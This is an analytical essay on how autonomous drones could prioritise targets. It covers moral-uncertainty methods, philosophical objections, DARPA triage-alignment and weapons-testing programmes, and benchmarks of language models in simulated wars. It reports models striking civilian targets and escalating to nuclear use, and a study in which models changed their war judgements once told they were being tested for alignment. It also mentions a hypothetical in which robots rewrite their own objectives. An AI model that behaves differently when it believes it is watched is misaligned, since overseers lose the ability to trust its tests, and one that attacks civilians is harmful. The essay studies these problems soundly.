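The last column of the table shows the main problem with the proposal. Doubling theory one's scores makes the launcher win, yet it changes nothing that a believer in theory one cares about. Under theory one, the launcher is still better than the radar, and the gaps between options keep the same relative sizes. A score needs a unit, just as a temperature needs Celsius or Fahrenheit, and theory one doesn't specify one. Multiplying its scores by any number above 4/3 makes the launcher win.

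This is harder to fix than the problem of scales in an ordinary weighted sum, where someone could define a score of 10 as thirty lives saved. The two theories disagree about how much saving thirty lives matters, so lives can't simply serve as the common unit.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using two theories that look easy to compare. Utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of people's years of life. Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years. For a 16-year-old, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, while the utilitarian gain is 9. If we treat giving this person the drug as equally important on both theories, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so the same assumption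 would make one prioritarian unit equal about 16.5 utilitarian units, and no single exchange rate fits both cases.

The same thing happens with the earlier views of the three targets. Suppose the commander has a credence of 0.6 in counting every life equally and 0.4 in counting the country's own soldiers double. Using the scores given earlier, the launcher gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 and the radar gets 3, so the drone should attack the launcher. But the commander could equally express the second view by counting each of the country's own soldiers as one and everyone else as a half. This halves the scores under that view without changing its ranking. The launcher now gets 2.2 and the radar 2.4, so the drone should attack the radar. The commander would have to decide whether loyalty means caring more about one's own soldiers or less about everyone else, which few commanders will have considered.

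Gustafsson and Torpman, who defend following one's favourite theory, are among the philosophers who conclude that such comparisons are never or almost never possible. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons seem obvious. If two theories agree about humans and differ only over whether animals matter, saving a human should count the same on both. Similarly, if two officers disagree only about whether enemy soldiers' lives count at all, they can use the value they both place on a civilian's life as the unit, and expected choiceworthiness then works well.

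Where theories share no such ground, one way to treat them equally is Ted Lockhart's proposal to count the best option as equally good under every theory, and the worst as equally bad. If the best scores 1 and the worst 0, doubling a theory's original scores makes no difference. With only the launcher and the radar in view, the launcher wins by 0.6 to 0.4, which are the commander's credences in the two theories. Suppose a convoy then appears that scores 0 under both theories. The radar is no longer the worst option under theory one, nor the launcher under theory two, so their scores there rise from 0 to 0.7 and 0.25 respectively. The radar now wins by 0.82 to 0.70, so adding a target that both theories rank last has changed the drone's choice between the other two.

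Critics also call Lockhart's use of the best and worst options arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues think that giving theories an equal say requires scaling their scores to have the same spread, a method they call variance voting. When applied only to the targets in view, variance voting gives the same two answers as Lockhart's rule in this example. Measuring the spread over every decision the drone might face would prevent the reversal, but someone would first have to list those decisions.

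If the theories provide only rankings, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, another voting method. With three targets, it can give 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. If the commander gives equal credence to the three views in the earlier table, the launcher gets 4 points, the radar 3 and the convoy 2. The launcher wins because it is never ranked last, which makes it a reasonable compromise, though the rule does not account for how strongly anyone objects to it.

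People still have to make the moral choice when they use these methods, because someone must supply the credences, and a commander is unlikely to have a reason for choosing 0.6 over 0.7. The methods are more useful as a check before launch. As with Wang's several sets of weights, the commander can be fairly confident in a target that ranks first across a wide range of credences and scales, but not in one that ranks first on only one scale.

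### The argument that moral judgement can't be programmed

So far we have assumed that a moral view can be written down as a formula. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser denied this. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better sensors and software could never remove. John Danaher sets out the core of their argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015). With the steps needed to apply it to weapons, it runs:

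1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people could state it fully as rules.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. A machine therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever or whatever decides whom to attack in a just war must be able to exercise moral judgement.
5. An autonomous weapon should therefore not decide whom to attack.

The second premise goes back to John McDowell's paper "Virtue and Reason" (1979). Following Aristotle, McDowell held that generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part, so applying even a subtle code of conduct mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all, a view known as moral particularism. One reason for this view is that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one case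 and against it in another. For example, a launcher's closeness to the platoon usually makes it more urgent to attack. But if it is so close that the blast would kill the soldiers, its closeness is a reason not to attack.

A programmer can add an exception for the blast, but particularists expect there will always be more exceptions. Many philosophers who believe in principles think that people need judgement to apply them, so giving a machine the principles wouldn't be enough to give it judgement.

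The disagreement between the three views of the targets doesn't support this premise, because each view could be written in a line or two of code. A particularist thinks no code is right, whereas the disagreement only makes it hard to know which code is right.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, disputes the premise, arguing that law and morality already resemble automata in their structure. This is more persuasive about law, since law is partly meant to make officials treat like cases alike. Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, offers a different explanation of why people's moral judgements don't fit a set of rules, which is that people are inconsistent and disagree with each other. On this account, critics are asking more of machines than of humans. Inconsistency surely explains some of the misfit, but even without people's mistakes,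 the pattern might be too complicated for anyone to write down.

### Learning without a list of rules

The first premise has held up less well. Danaher pointed out in 2015 that a machine can learn from many examples without anyone listing the principles behind them. Today's language models can discuss unfamiliar moral cases at length, though nobody gave them a complete list of rules for doing so.

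A defender might reply that a trained model is still a program, so its judgement is in code. But this gives "codifiable" a second meaning, and the argument seems to work only by switching between the two. If "codifiable" means that people could write the rules down, the second premise is plausible but the first is false, because a machine could learn to judge without written rules. If it means that some program could produce the right judgements, the first premise is true, but the second becomes the much stronger claim that no program, however large, could judge as well as a wise person. McDowell's point about codes of conduct doesn't establish that. Arandjelović adds that the human brain also obeys the laws of physics, so interpreting a rule must be a physical process.

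Purves and colleagues could still argue that moral judgement requires consciousness or practical wisdom, which they think no computer will have. They might be right, but that would be a different argument, which doesn't depend on whether moral judgement can be codified.

Learned systems have their own weaknesses. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) imagines a machine trained on lawful actions in war without being told the law explicitly. At best, it would learn something close to the rule that deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. Nobody can easily inspect what it has learned, so nobody can be sure that it would act as the rule requires in an unfamiliar situation. Schieman also thought such systems were prone to failure when conditions change. They have improved a great deal since, but good behaviour in familiar cases still doesn't prove that a system has learned a rule that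 has no exceptions.

This matters more for prohibitions than for priorities. A designer can separately enforce a ban on attacking civilians, as Arkin did with the governor. For priorities, a rough learned tendency to put launchers first may be closer to what a commander wants than a strict rule.

### Whether a weapon needs full moral judgement

The fourth premise, that the weapon itself must be able to exercise moral judgement, is also doubtful. Soldiers have to obey the laws of war, which require much less than a complete grasp of morality. Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, argues that a targeting decision isn't always morally flawed just because a machine made it. In a passage that Arandjelović quotes, Burri suggests that a conscientious commander could use the weapon only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. An area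 of open sea containing only enemy warships might qualify.

Even the law is hard to put into code, however. Schieman notes that it depends on words such as "reasonable", whose meaning varies from one community to another. Its rules also affect each other's meaning. For example, a 1907 ban on killing enemies "treacherously" is generally read as a ban on assassination, which someone who read only that sentence would be unlikely to guess. Language models have made words such as "reasonable" less of a problem, because they learn how people use them from a vast number of examples. They can also read the related rules and commentary.

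Like Arkin's governor, Burri's solution doesn't settle which permissible attack to make. In a valley where every vehicle is a lawful target and no civilians live, the drone could still use its last munition on an empty truck while the launcher fired at the platoon. The commander would have to limit the drone to places where it can also recognise what makes one target much more important than another, or where a poor choice would do little harm.

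A machine without moral judgement might also do better than a person who has it. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and misreads the battlefield, and so attacks the wrong target 20 percent of the time. A machine that understands nothing about morality but sees and reacts better attacks the wrong target only 5 percent of the time. The example uses invented figures to show that good moral judgement is only one of the things that prevent wrongful attacks. Someone who still prefers the soldier has to explain why avoiding mistakes of moral judgement matters more than the number of people wrongly attacked.

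### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues accepted some of this and offered a second argument that would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. They hold that anyone deciding matters of life and death in war should act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires an attitude such as a belief or a desire, and they think a machine running on algorithms has none. On their view, if the drone destroys the launcher and saves the platoon, it doesn't do so for the soldiers' sake.

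Their main example is a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself from invasion (quoted at length in Dombrovszki, 2021, *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*). He obeys orders, attacks only combatants and never uses disproportionate force, but he does this because he likes following orders, and the suffering he causes means nothing to him. They argue that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be just as troubled by sending an autonomous weapon. They accept that other considerations, such as saving more lives, could outweigh the objection.

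Dombrovszki replies that just war theory traditionally requires the right intention from leaders who take a country to war, not from each soldier, and that it may be enough for commanders to give orders with the right intention. Armed forces also want a weapon without feelings. The reply weakens the argument, but it works better for some orders than others. A commander who orders the drone to attack the launcher to save the platoon has a good reason for the attack, but if the drone picks the launcher because of a setting that nobody thought about, no one chose the launcher for any reason.

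According to Arandjelović, Burri responds to the example of the sociopath by saying that the sociopath would do something terrible if a superior ordered it, whereas the argument is supposed to apply to a machine that always acts correctly. This is a good reply for an imaginary perfect machine, but a real drone is more like the sociopath, since it would carry out a badly chosen ranking as efficiently as a good one.

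Arandjelović doubts that human soldiers usually kill for the right reasons either, since few understand the morality of the war they are fighting, and sees no basis for denying that machines act for reasons, if a reason is just stored knowledge that leads an agent to act, whether it is stored in neurons or software. That definition may be too broad, because it would almost include a thermostat. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later put the objection differently, arguing that machines can't understand the value of human life. Such understanding requires more than stored knowledge, and many human soldiers would have it even if they had never thought about whether their war was just.

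The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects the idea that an autonomous weapon decides anything, which would leave only human reasons to judge. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that such weapons still deserve scrutiny because they change the role of human decision-makers. That seems right for target priorities, whether or not we call the machine's output a decision, because a commander may have good reasons for sending a drone into the valley but none for preferring the radar to the launcher.

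According to Bellaby, a weapon that could really reflect on the morality of its instructions could also disagree with them, which would make it too unpredictable for military use. Human soldiers sometimes disagree with their orders too, and we admire those who refuse wicked ones. But an armed force would need a lot of trust in a machine's moral judgement before letting it reject a commander's ranking.

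The right-reasons argument doesn't favour any particular ranking. At most, it is a reason not to let a machine choose, to be weighed against what the machine achieves. If sending a drone instead of a pilot would save two more soldiers, it would be hard to tell those soldiers' families that sending the pilot was better because the pilot would have cared.

### Three standards for a defensible choice

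People who ask for a defensible way of ranking targets may have different standards in mind. The most demanding is that the ranking follow true moral principles. A conscientious commander wants this, but it is a poor test of a weapon because there is no agreed list of moral truths to check the drone's ranking against. The standard can still rule out some rankings, since we don't need a complete moral theory to know that a drone shouldn't prefer the radar with the larger crew because more people would die.

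A second standard is that reasonable people could accept the principles behind the ranking, even if they would have preferred others. T. M. Scanlon proposed a similar standard in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The platoon could reasonably reject a rule of attacking whichever target the software stored first, since it exposes them to danger without benefiting anyone else. A rule that counts the country's own soldiers double is harder to judge, because a family living beside the launcher could object to it, and the soldiers could object to a rule that gave them no special weight. Kasher and Yadlin disagree with Margalit and Walzer about which objection is stronger, though all four seem reasonable. The standard therefore excludes careless rankings but may still allow several serious ones.

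The third standard is practical and requires only that the weapon perform no worse than a competent soldier. Others have proposed similar but slightly different standards. Don Howard, in *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, wants autonomous weapons to do better than the average human soldier, while a standard on the Blog of the APA is that they match human-controlled systems in following the laws of war. These differences matter because a weapon can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose average officers make a serious mistake in 20 of 100 exercises and competent ones in 5. A drone that makes 10 such mistakes does better than the average officer but worse than a competent one.

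Some critics reject comparisons between humans and machines altogether. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to several of them, Heller finds it unclear whether they object to the comparison itself or expect machines to do worse. Experiments could test that expectation. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* gives a more basic reason for doubt, which is that the laws of war were designed around human abilities and limitations. A machine might therefore comply with them in ways their drafters never intended.

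Comparing an autonomous weapon with soldiers works best where people agree on what counts as a mistake, such as attacking an ambulance. The comparison is less decisive about which target to attack first. If half of all competent officers would attack the launcher and half the radar, a drone that attacked either would meet the standard. But if no competent officer would attack the convoy, a drone that did so would need a very strong justification.

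## Copying trusted people's priorities and testing the machines

If half of all competent officers would attack the launcher and the other half the radar, a commander could choose one officer whose judgement they trust and have the drone do what that officer would do. The designer then has to find out only what that officer would choose, which is much easier than establishing which target is better.

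Researchers have tried this idea on battlefield triage, in which medics with too many casualties must choose whom to treat first. In March 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to match software's decisions to those of trusted people. DARPA (2022) explained that two seasoned military leaders may decide differently in the same situation, and that there is often no single right answer.

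*DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the software. Engineers often judge whether to trust a system by its error rate instead.

### How the software copies a medic

The researchers describe a person's judgement as a set of attributes, such as risk aversion, and measure each from the person's choices in hypothetical emergencies. They then instruct a language model to choose as someone with those attributes would. The dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) consists of triage cases in which each answer shows a high or low level of some attribute.

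*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. With no attribute set, the software chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. When the researchers set it to give heavy weight to what people deserve, it chose to treat the other patient first because that patient had more "moral merit".

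They also tested four language models on six attributes. When the models weren't told the target level, they matched it about half the time, as we would expect of software that gives the same answer whether the target is high or low. When the instructions described the target, they matched it 66 to 75 percent of the time. The models were fairly small, and current ones would probably do better.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, then studied whether medics trust software that shares their priorities. They measured four attributes:

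- merit focus, or how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus, or how far someone ranks patients by how closely they are connected with the medic's own unit
- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger during triage
- search or stay, or how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found

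The researchers recruited 75 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Participants first answered questions that measured the four attributes. They then saw decisions by software matched to their own levels, by software set to very different levels, and by a baseline with no levels set, and rated how much they trusted each.

Trust rose only slightly with the closeness of the match. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so the closeness of the match accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to delegate to either the matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time.

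These results are compatible because a slight preference is enough to settle a forced choice. A medic who rates one system 3.6 out of 5 and the other 3.4 will choose the first, and most medics could do the same even if their ratings varied widely for other reasons. The 85 percent figure also comes from a choice between two pieces of software, so it doesn't show that medics would rather delegate to the matched system than to a colleague.

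The attribute levels also predicted how people behaved in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated patients, so the questions seem to have measured something real. British medics took part in a related trial at Colchester and RAF Brize Norton in October 2025, according to Pathfinder International.

### Trust and the order of treatment

In this study, trust largely reflects agreement. The researchers gave each medic a system with that medic's own priorities, so a medic who ranked patients badly would tend to trust software that ranked them badly in the same way. Two medics might disagree about whether to treat a wounded prisoner before a less seriously hurt soldier from their own unit. They can't both be right, but each might prefer the system that agrees with them, and the study would count both systems as successes.

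The law settles this particular disagreement in favor of treating the prisoner first. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The rule protects wounded soldiers on both sides, and Additional Protocol I has a similar rule that also covers civilians.

Two of the four attributes conflict with this rule. A medic with a high merit focus might treat the prisoner last for planting the bomb that hurt everyone, and one with a high affiliation focus might treat a comrade's broken arm before a stranger's heavy bleeding. Even using these attributes to break ties is doubtful, because blame and unit membership are not medical reasons. A medic with two equally urgent patients could start with the nearer one instead.

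Researchers can measure a preference without endorsing it, and these researchers can set both attributes to their lowest level. But they also matched the software to real participants on all four attributes at once. Software that faithfully copied a medic who strongly favours their own unit would break the Geneva rule whenever that medic would.

A designer could apply the law first, as Arkin's governor does, and copy the medic only where several lawful choices remain. That would leave decisions about how much danger to accept and when to stop looking for more casualties, which the rule on the order of treatment doesn't settle. Medics can reasonably differ on both, so copying a trusted person makes much more sense for these decisions than for the order of treatment.

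Trust is even weaker evidence that a machine chooses well when the people who trust it have no expertise. Shortland, Cohn and colleagues deliberately recruited 263 civilians with no medical training for a pilot study of trust in triage software. Such a study can show how trust forms, but the participants' trust is little evidence that the software has picked the right patient.

### From triage to targets

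Choosing targets resembles triage in that both involve too few resources, little time and experts who disagree. The choice in triage between searching and staying also has a close counterpart, because a drone that can see a radar has to either attack it or look for a launcher. An armed force could measure how long its best officers would keep looking and set the drone to do the same.

A designer who copied an officer's priorities among targets, however, would have fewer legal rules to check them against than in triage. The law allows only one consideration to determine the order in triage, but it mostly leaves the order among lawful targets open, apart from the rule in Article 57(3) about targets with a similar military advantage. Protecting one's own platoon is an ordinary reason for attacking a launcher, even though favouring one's own unit is unlawful in triage.

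Suppose two trusted captains work through the same 40 exercises. The first protects the nearest friendly troops in 34 of them and the second in 15. A drone matched to the first captain would usually attack the launcher, and one matched to the second would more often attack the radar. Even if both drones copied their captains perfectly, the commander would still have to decide which captain to copy. Averaging the two would give the drone priorities that neither captain holds.

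It is also harder to find out which officers deserve trust than which medics do. A medic who treats the wrong patient first may see the other one die, and doctors can review the case afterwards. An officer who attacks the launcher rarely learns how next week's bombers would have fared if the radar had been attacked instead, because the campaign happens only once. An officer with poor priorities could therefore keep an excellent reputation for a long time.

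Officers choosing targets might well prefer software that shares their priorities, as medics did, but the In the Moment results come from people judging medical decisions. The programme's second phase moved to cybersecurity. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the contractors, it began in April 2025 and aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which software acts without a person supervising it. The difference between trust and correctness matters more there, because nobody would be watching for a bad choice.

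### ASIMOV and the REBAR benchmark

A separate DARPA programme, named ASIMOV after the science-fiction writer, is about how to test autonomous weapons, regardless of whose priorities they follow. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for it in December 2024. The recipients include Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work. The contractors are looking for numerical measures of how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a machine is to handle it. They are not building weapons or writing software to control them.

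T. J. Klausutis, who manages DARPA's ASIMOV programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." *ASIMOV* defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide military personnel. Following the commander's intent is a central part of the work. Because the definition describes the values armed forces already hold, a drone could score well against it by faithfully serving mistaken priorities.

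*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) presents a DARPA-funded benchmark of this kind. It breaks five broad principles, such as reliability and traceability, into 135 things that a computer can check in a simulation. The researchers then tested a simulated four-rotor drone that searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them.

The drone received a rough location and a priority for each target, along with the age of the information, and chose which target to look for first. In two runs that differed only in the order of priority, it took different routes. Like the Golden Horde bombs, the drone shows that software can act on a ranking that people give it, though two runs are only a demonstration.

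In the main trial, Diller and colleagues tested the drone in 215 simulated configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone was good at recognising enemy vehicles, civilians and other objects, and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets with civilians nearby, even in configurations that counted as easy. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

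This is the paper's most useful result because it separates two abilities that people easily confuse. The drone could identify someone as a civilian, but it failed to use that information when marking a target. It would have scored well on a test that covered only recognition and mission success. The same could happen with priorities if a drone recognised that a launcher was aiming at a platoon but gave this no weight when choosing what to attack.

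### What "ethical difficulty" measures

The benchmark gives each configuration a rating for ethical difficulty. In the paper's worked example, on detecting vehicles, the rating depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Each factor gets a rating of up to 100, and the lowest of the four is the overall rating.

Under this rule, a drone looking for vehicles from 6,000 metres, through the thickest fog and eight hours from noon, faces a test with a difficulty of only 10, as long as it isn't raining. Diller and colleagues use it because passing such a test shows nothing about how the drone copes with rain, so it shouldn't earn a high score. That caution makes sense when a drone passes, but the rule works badly when a drone fails, because one that missed a vehicle in the fog would appear to have failed an easy test.

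The rule also means that failing one part of a test can raise the score. In another of the paper's examples, a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest of these, 30. In the next run it fails the first check. The benchmark leaves that check out of the score, which rises to 50, the lower of the two remaining difficulties. The failure lowers a separate figure from 100 to about 67 percent, so anyone comparing two drones has to read both numbers.

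Rain and fog make it harder for a drone to see, which matters morally when a mistake could kill someone, but they have little to do with how hard it is to choose between targets. Suppose that on a clear morning a drone has a perfect view of a launcher aiming at a platoon, a family living beside the launcher, and a radar that threatens next week's bombers. This would be an easy case by the factors in the worked example, but the officer who has to rank the launcher and the radar would find it just as hard as in fog.

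The factors in the main trial come closer to ethics, since having many civilians near the target restricts what the drone may do. Users can also change the tables of factors, so someone could add a measure of how strongly the drone's objectives conflict. They would then need a rule for what counts as passing. Such a rule is fairly easy to write for marking targets near civilians. For the launcher and the radar, the tester could require the drone to follow the commander's ranking, but that would test only whether the drone obeys.

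### Language models in simulated wars

Other researchers have put language models in charge of simulated wars to see what they attack. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. In each crisis, the same model controlled six nations over 14 turns, choosing from 30 possible actions. Fifteen of these were strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station.

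All three models attacked civilian targets. Gemini did so at least once in 16.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7 percent. Gemini averaged 0.9 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Llama 3.5.

Six nations each taking three actions a turn for 14 turns would take 252 actions. If the models had picked at random, 42 of those would have been strikes on civilian targets. Llama's 3.5 is far below that, so the models did mostly avoid these targets. But doing better than chance is a low standard, because no army would accept an officer who occasionally bombed a refugee camp.

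The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the models' chosen strikes rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of a single decision would have missed this change, which suggests that testers should check whether a drone's priorities are the same at the end of a long mission as at the beginning.

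Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The measures also leave out strikes on military targets, so they can't show how a model prioritizes among those targets. A model that attacked a weapons factory while an enemy airbase was launching bombers would have received the same scores as one that attacked the airbase.

A model can attack civilians in a simulation and still do well on a test of the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and the best, including GPT-4o, answered about 95 percent correctly. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. A model can choose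 it without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a weapon would have to do.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing decisions. It tested nine models on the plans they produced for 136 situations drawn from real conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92 percent of cases where a legal limit applied. The weakest, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, did so in 31 percent. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations. Models that broke a rule had usually not identified it as applicable.

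The weak results matter because a weapon that has lost contact may have to run a small model on board. The three small models complied in 31 to 39 percent of instances. Compressing them to save memory reduced this to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent, and they still took about 20 seconds to reach a decision. Two of the three dated from 2024, so current small models would probably do better, but the loss from compression is worth checking in any model before an armed force puts it in a drone.

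Li and colleagues also scored the models on their choice of targets, and found that they often set poor priorities in wars against irregular fighters. Experts wrote checklists defining the right priorities, and three of the nine models under test used them to do the scoring. This is a reasonable way to catch plans that no competent officer would propose. But where experts disagree, a model can lose marks just for siding with a different expert from the one who wrote the checklist.

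Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) reported that the newest models usually agreed to mark targets in drone and satellite images and often marked civilians or surrendering soldiers. The study did not measure accuracy or compliance with the laws of war.

### Objectives and deadlines

Two studies of simulated nuclear crises suggest that a model's priorities depend heavily on the task's setup. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 games. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. No model ever chose to accommodate its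 opponent or withdraw.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Their models found ways out of a crisis between two nuclear powers, even after one side received extra weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The researchers suspect that objectives matter more than any built-in aggression, but note that a few runs can't show this and that their game differed from Payne's in other ways.

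A leader in a nuclear crisis faces a very different choice from a drone above a road, so neither study shows which target a drone would attack. But they do give testers a reason to vary the deadline and the wording of the order. A drone that sensibly weighs the launcher against the radar with forty minutes of fuel left might choose differently with five, or after an order to "destroy the enemy's air defences" instead of "support the air campaign".

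### Priorities that change under test

Even a thorough test may mislead if a model behaves differently when told about the test. In September 2026, Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* studied this with 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios set each of five factors to low or high: the probability of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost.

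Five factors with two levels each give 32 scenarios. Each model rated every scenario ten times in two versions, which gave 12,800 ratings across all models. The versions were identical except that one began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

That sentence lowered the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell for all 20 models. It also changed which factor affected the ratings most. Without the sentence, that factor was the probability of success for 17 models and civilian deaths for the other three. With it, the factor was civilian deaths for 12 models.

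The data mostly don't support the idea that the sentence made the models give more weight to civilians. The ratings in the test version bunched together near zero, so Chupilkin rescaled them to compare how much each factor mattered relative to the spread of the ratings.

| Factor | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian deaths | 0.81 | 0.88 |
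| Support at home | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military deaths | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The effect of civilian deaths barely changed, and the small increase could be due to chance. Civilian deaths became the most influential factor because the probability of success came to matter less. Soldiers' deaths also mattered less, which is an undesirable result in a test for human values.

Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were being deceptive. The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so the models may have treated it as a hint about what the user wanted. The study also concerns whether to start a war, and a model could handle the choice between two lawful targets differently. Even so, the study gives a good reason to doubt that a machine will use the same priorities on a mission as in a test it has been told about.

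Chupilkin's method could also help reveal a language model's priorities, which nobody can look up. Staff could describe a launcher and a radar to the drone's model and vary five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the launcher is aiming at friendly troops and whether civilians live beside it. The model's choices in the 32 cases would show roughly how much each fact affects them, and staff could compare this with the commander's priorities.

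A test that describes facts only as "low" or "high" can't show how many civilian deaths the model would accept to save a platoon, so staff would have to vary the numbers too. They should also present every case to the model twice, once as an announced test and once as an ordinary mission. If the model puts the launcher first in one version and the radar first in the other, staff can't yet tell the commander which it would attack.

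## Who sets the ranking and who answers for it

A commander who can't tell which target a drone would attack first has given up part of the job of command, perhaps without meaning to. The political theorist Heather Roff described a more general version of this as the Strategic Robot Problem. Roff thought that to understand what autonomous weapons would do to armed forces, we have to look at how those forces come up with targets in the first place. In outline, the argument runs:

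1. Staff draw up a target list by working out what an operation is meant to achieve and which enemy losses would do most to achieve it.
2. Drawing up a target list is therefore a strategic act.
3. In an armed force, strategic acts belong to commanders.
4. A machine that draws up target lists therefore undermines the chain of command and makes the people in it redundant.

Roff concluded that there are both moral and practical reasons for caution about giving weapons more autonomy.

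The first two steps are convincing, because a target's worth depends on the plan. The last step is weaker, because commanders already leave most of this work to others. A captain who drafts a target list doesn't displace the general, who can question the list, change it or replace the captain. A machine that drafted the list wouldn't either, as long as the general really reviewed it.

But a general who approves 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark warns that people tend to overestimate how reliable information from AI is, and may feel they have no choice but to trust it in fast and confusing situations. Roff's problem may therefore be worse for headquarters software that proposes hundreds of targets than for a drone with two munitions.

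### Applying a list and making one

Roff's argument doesn't apply directly to the Harpy or the Golden Horde bombs, because neither weapon made a target list. People made the strategic decisions when they wrote the Harpy's library of radar signals and the bombs' priorities.

One way to test whether a weapon is only applying a list is to ask whether anyone with the same list and facts would have to make the same choice. If the orders rank launchers above radars and the drone finds one of each within easy reach, anyone following the orders would attack the launcher. If the commander has marked both "priority one", two careful people could choose differently, so the drone's choice depends partly on something the commander didn't supply. If the commander orders the drone only to "help the river crossing", the drone's software has to make the whole list.

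Real operations can fall in between. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could identify and prioritise targets with its own computer vision, even after losing its radio link. Choosing one bomber from a row of identical ones is hardly a strategic decision. But if the row included a rare radar aircraft, the choice could affect the whole air war, and the software would be making some of the decisions that Roff wanted to keep for commanders.

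Small choices can also add up to a strategy. Suppose a force sends out 200 drones in a week, and 60 of them each find a launcher and a radar of equal rank. If the software breaks every tie in favour of the radar, the force attacks 60 radars and leaves 60 launchers alone. This shifts the campaign from the ground war to the air war without anyone at headquarters deciding to do so. Staff could notice the shift by counting what the drones attack and what they pass over, if the drones record both.

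### When nobody foresaw the choice

*Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Roff, 2011) describes a hypothetical war in 2034 in which several robots rewrite their own objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. Observers call for war crimes trials, but it is unclear whom to try.

A more ordinary failure raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a drone's trainers happened to use two-week exercises, and the drone learned to prefer radars as a result. A commander who doesn't know this ranks launchers and radars equally. The drone finds one of each and attacks the radar, and the launcher kills four soldiers.

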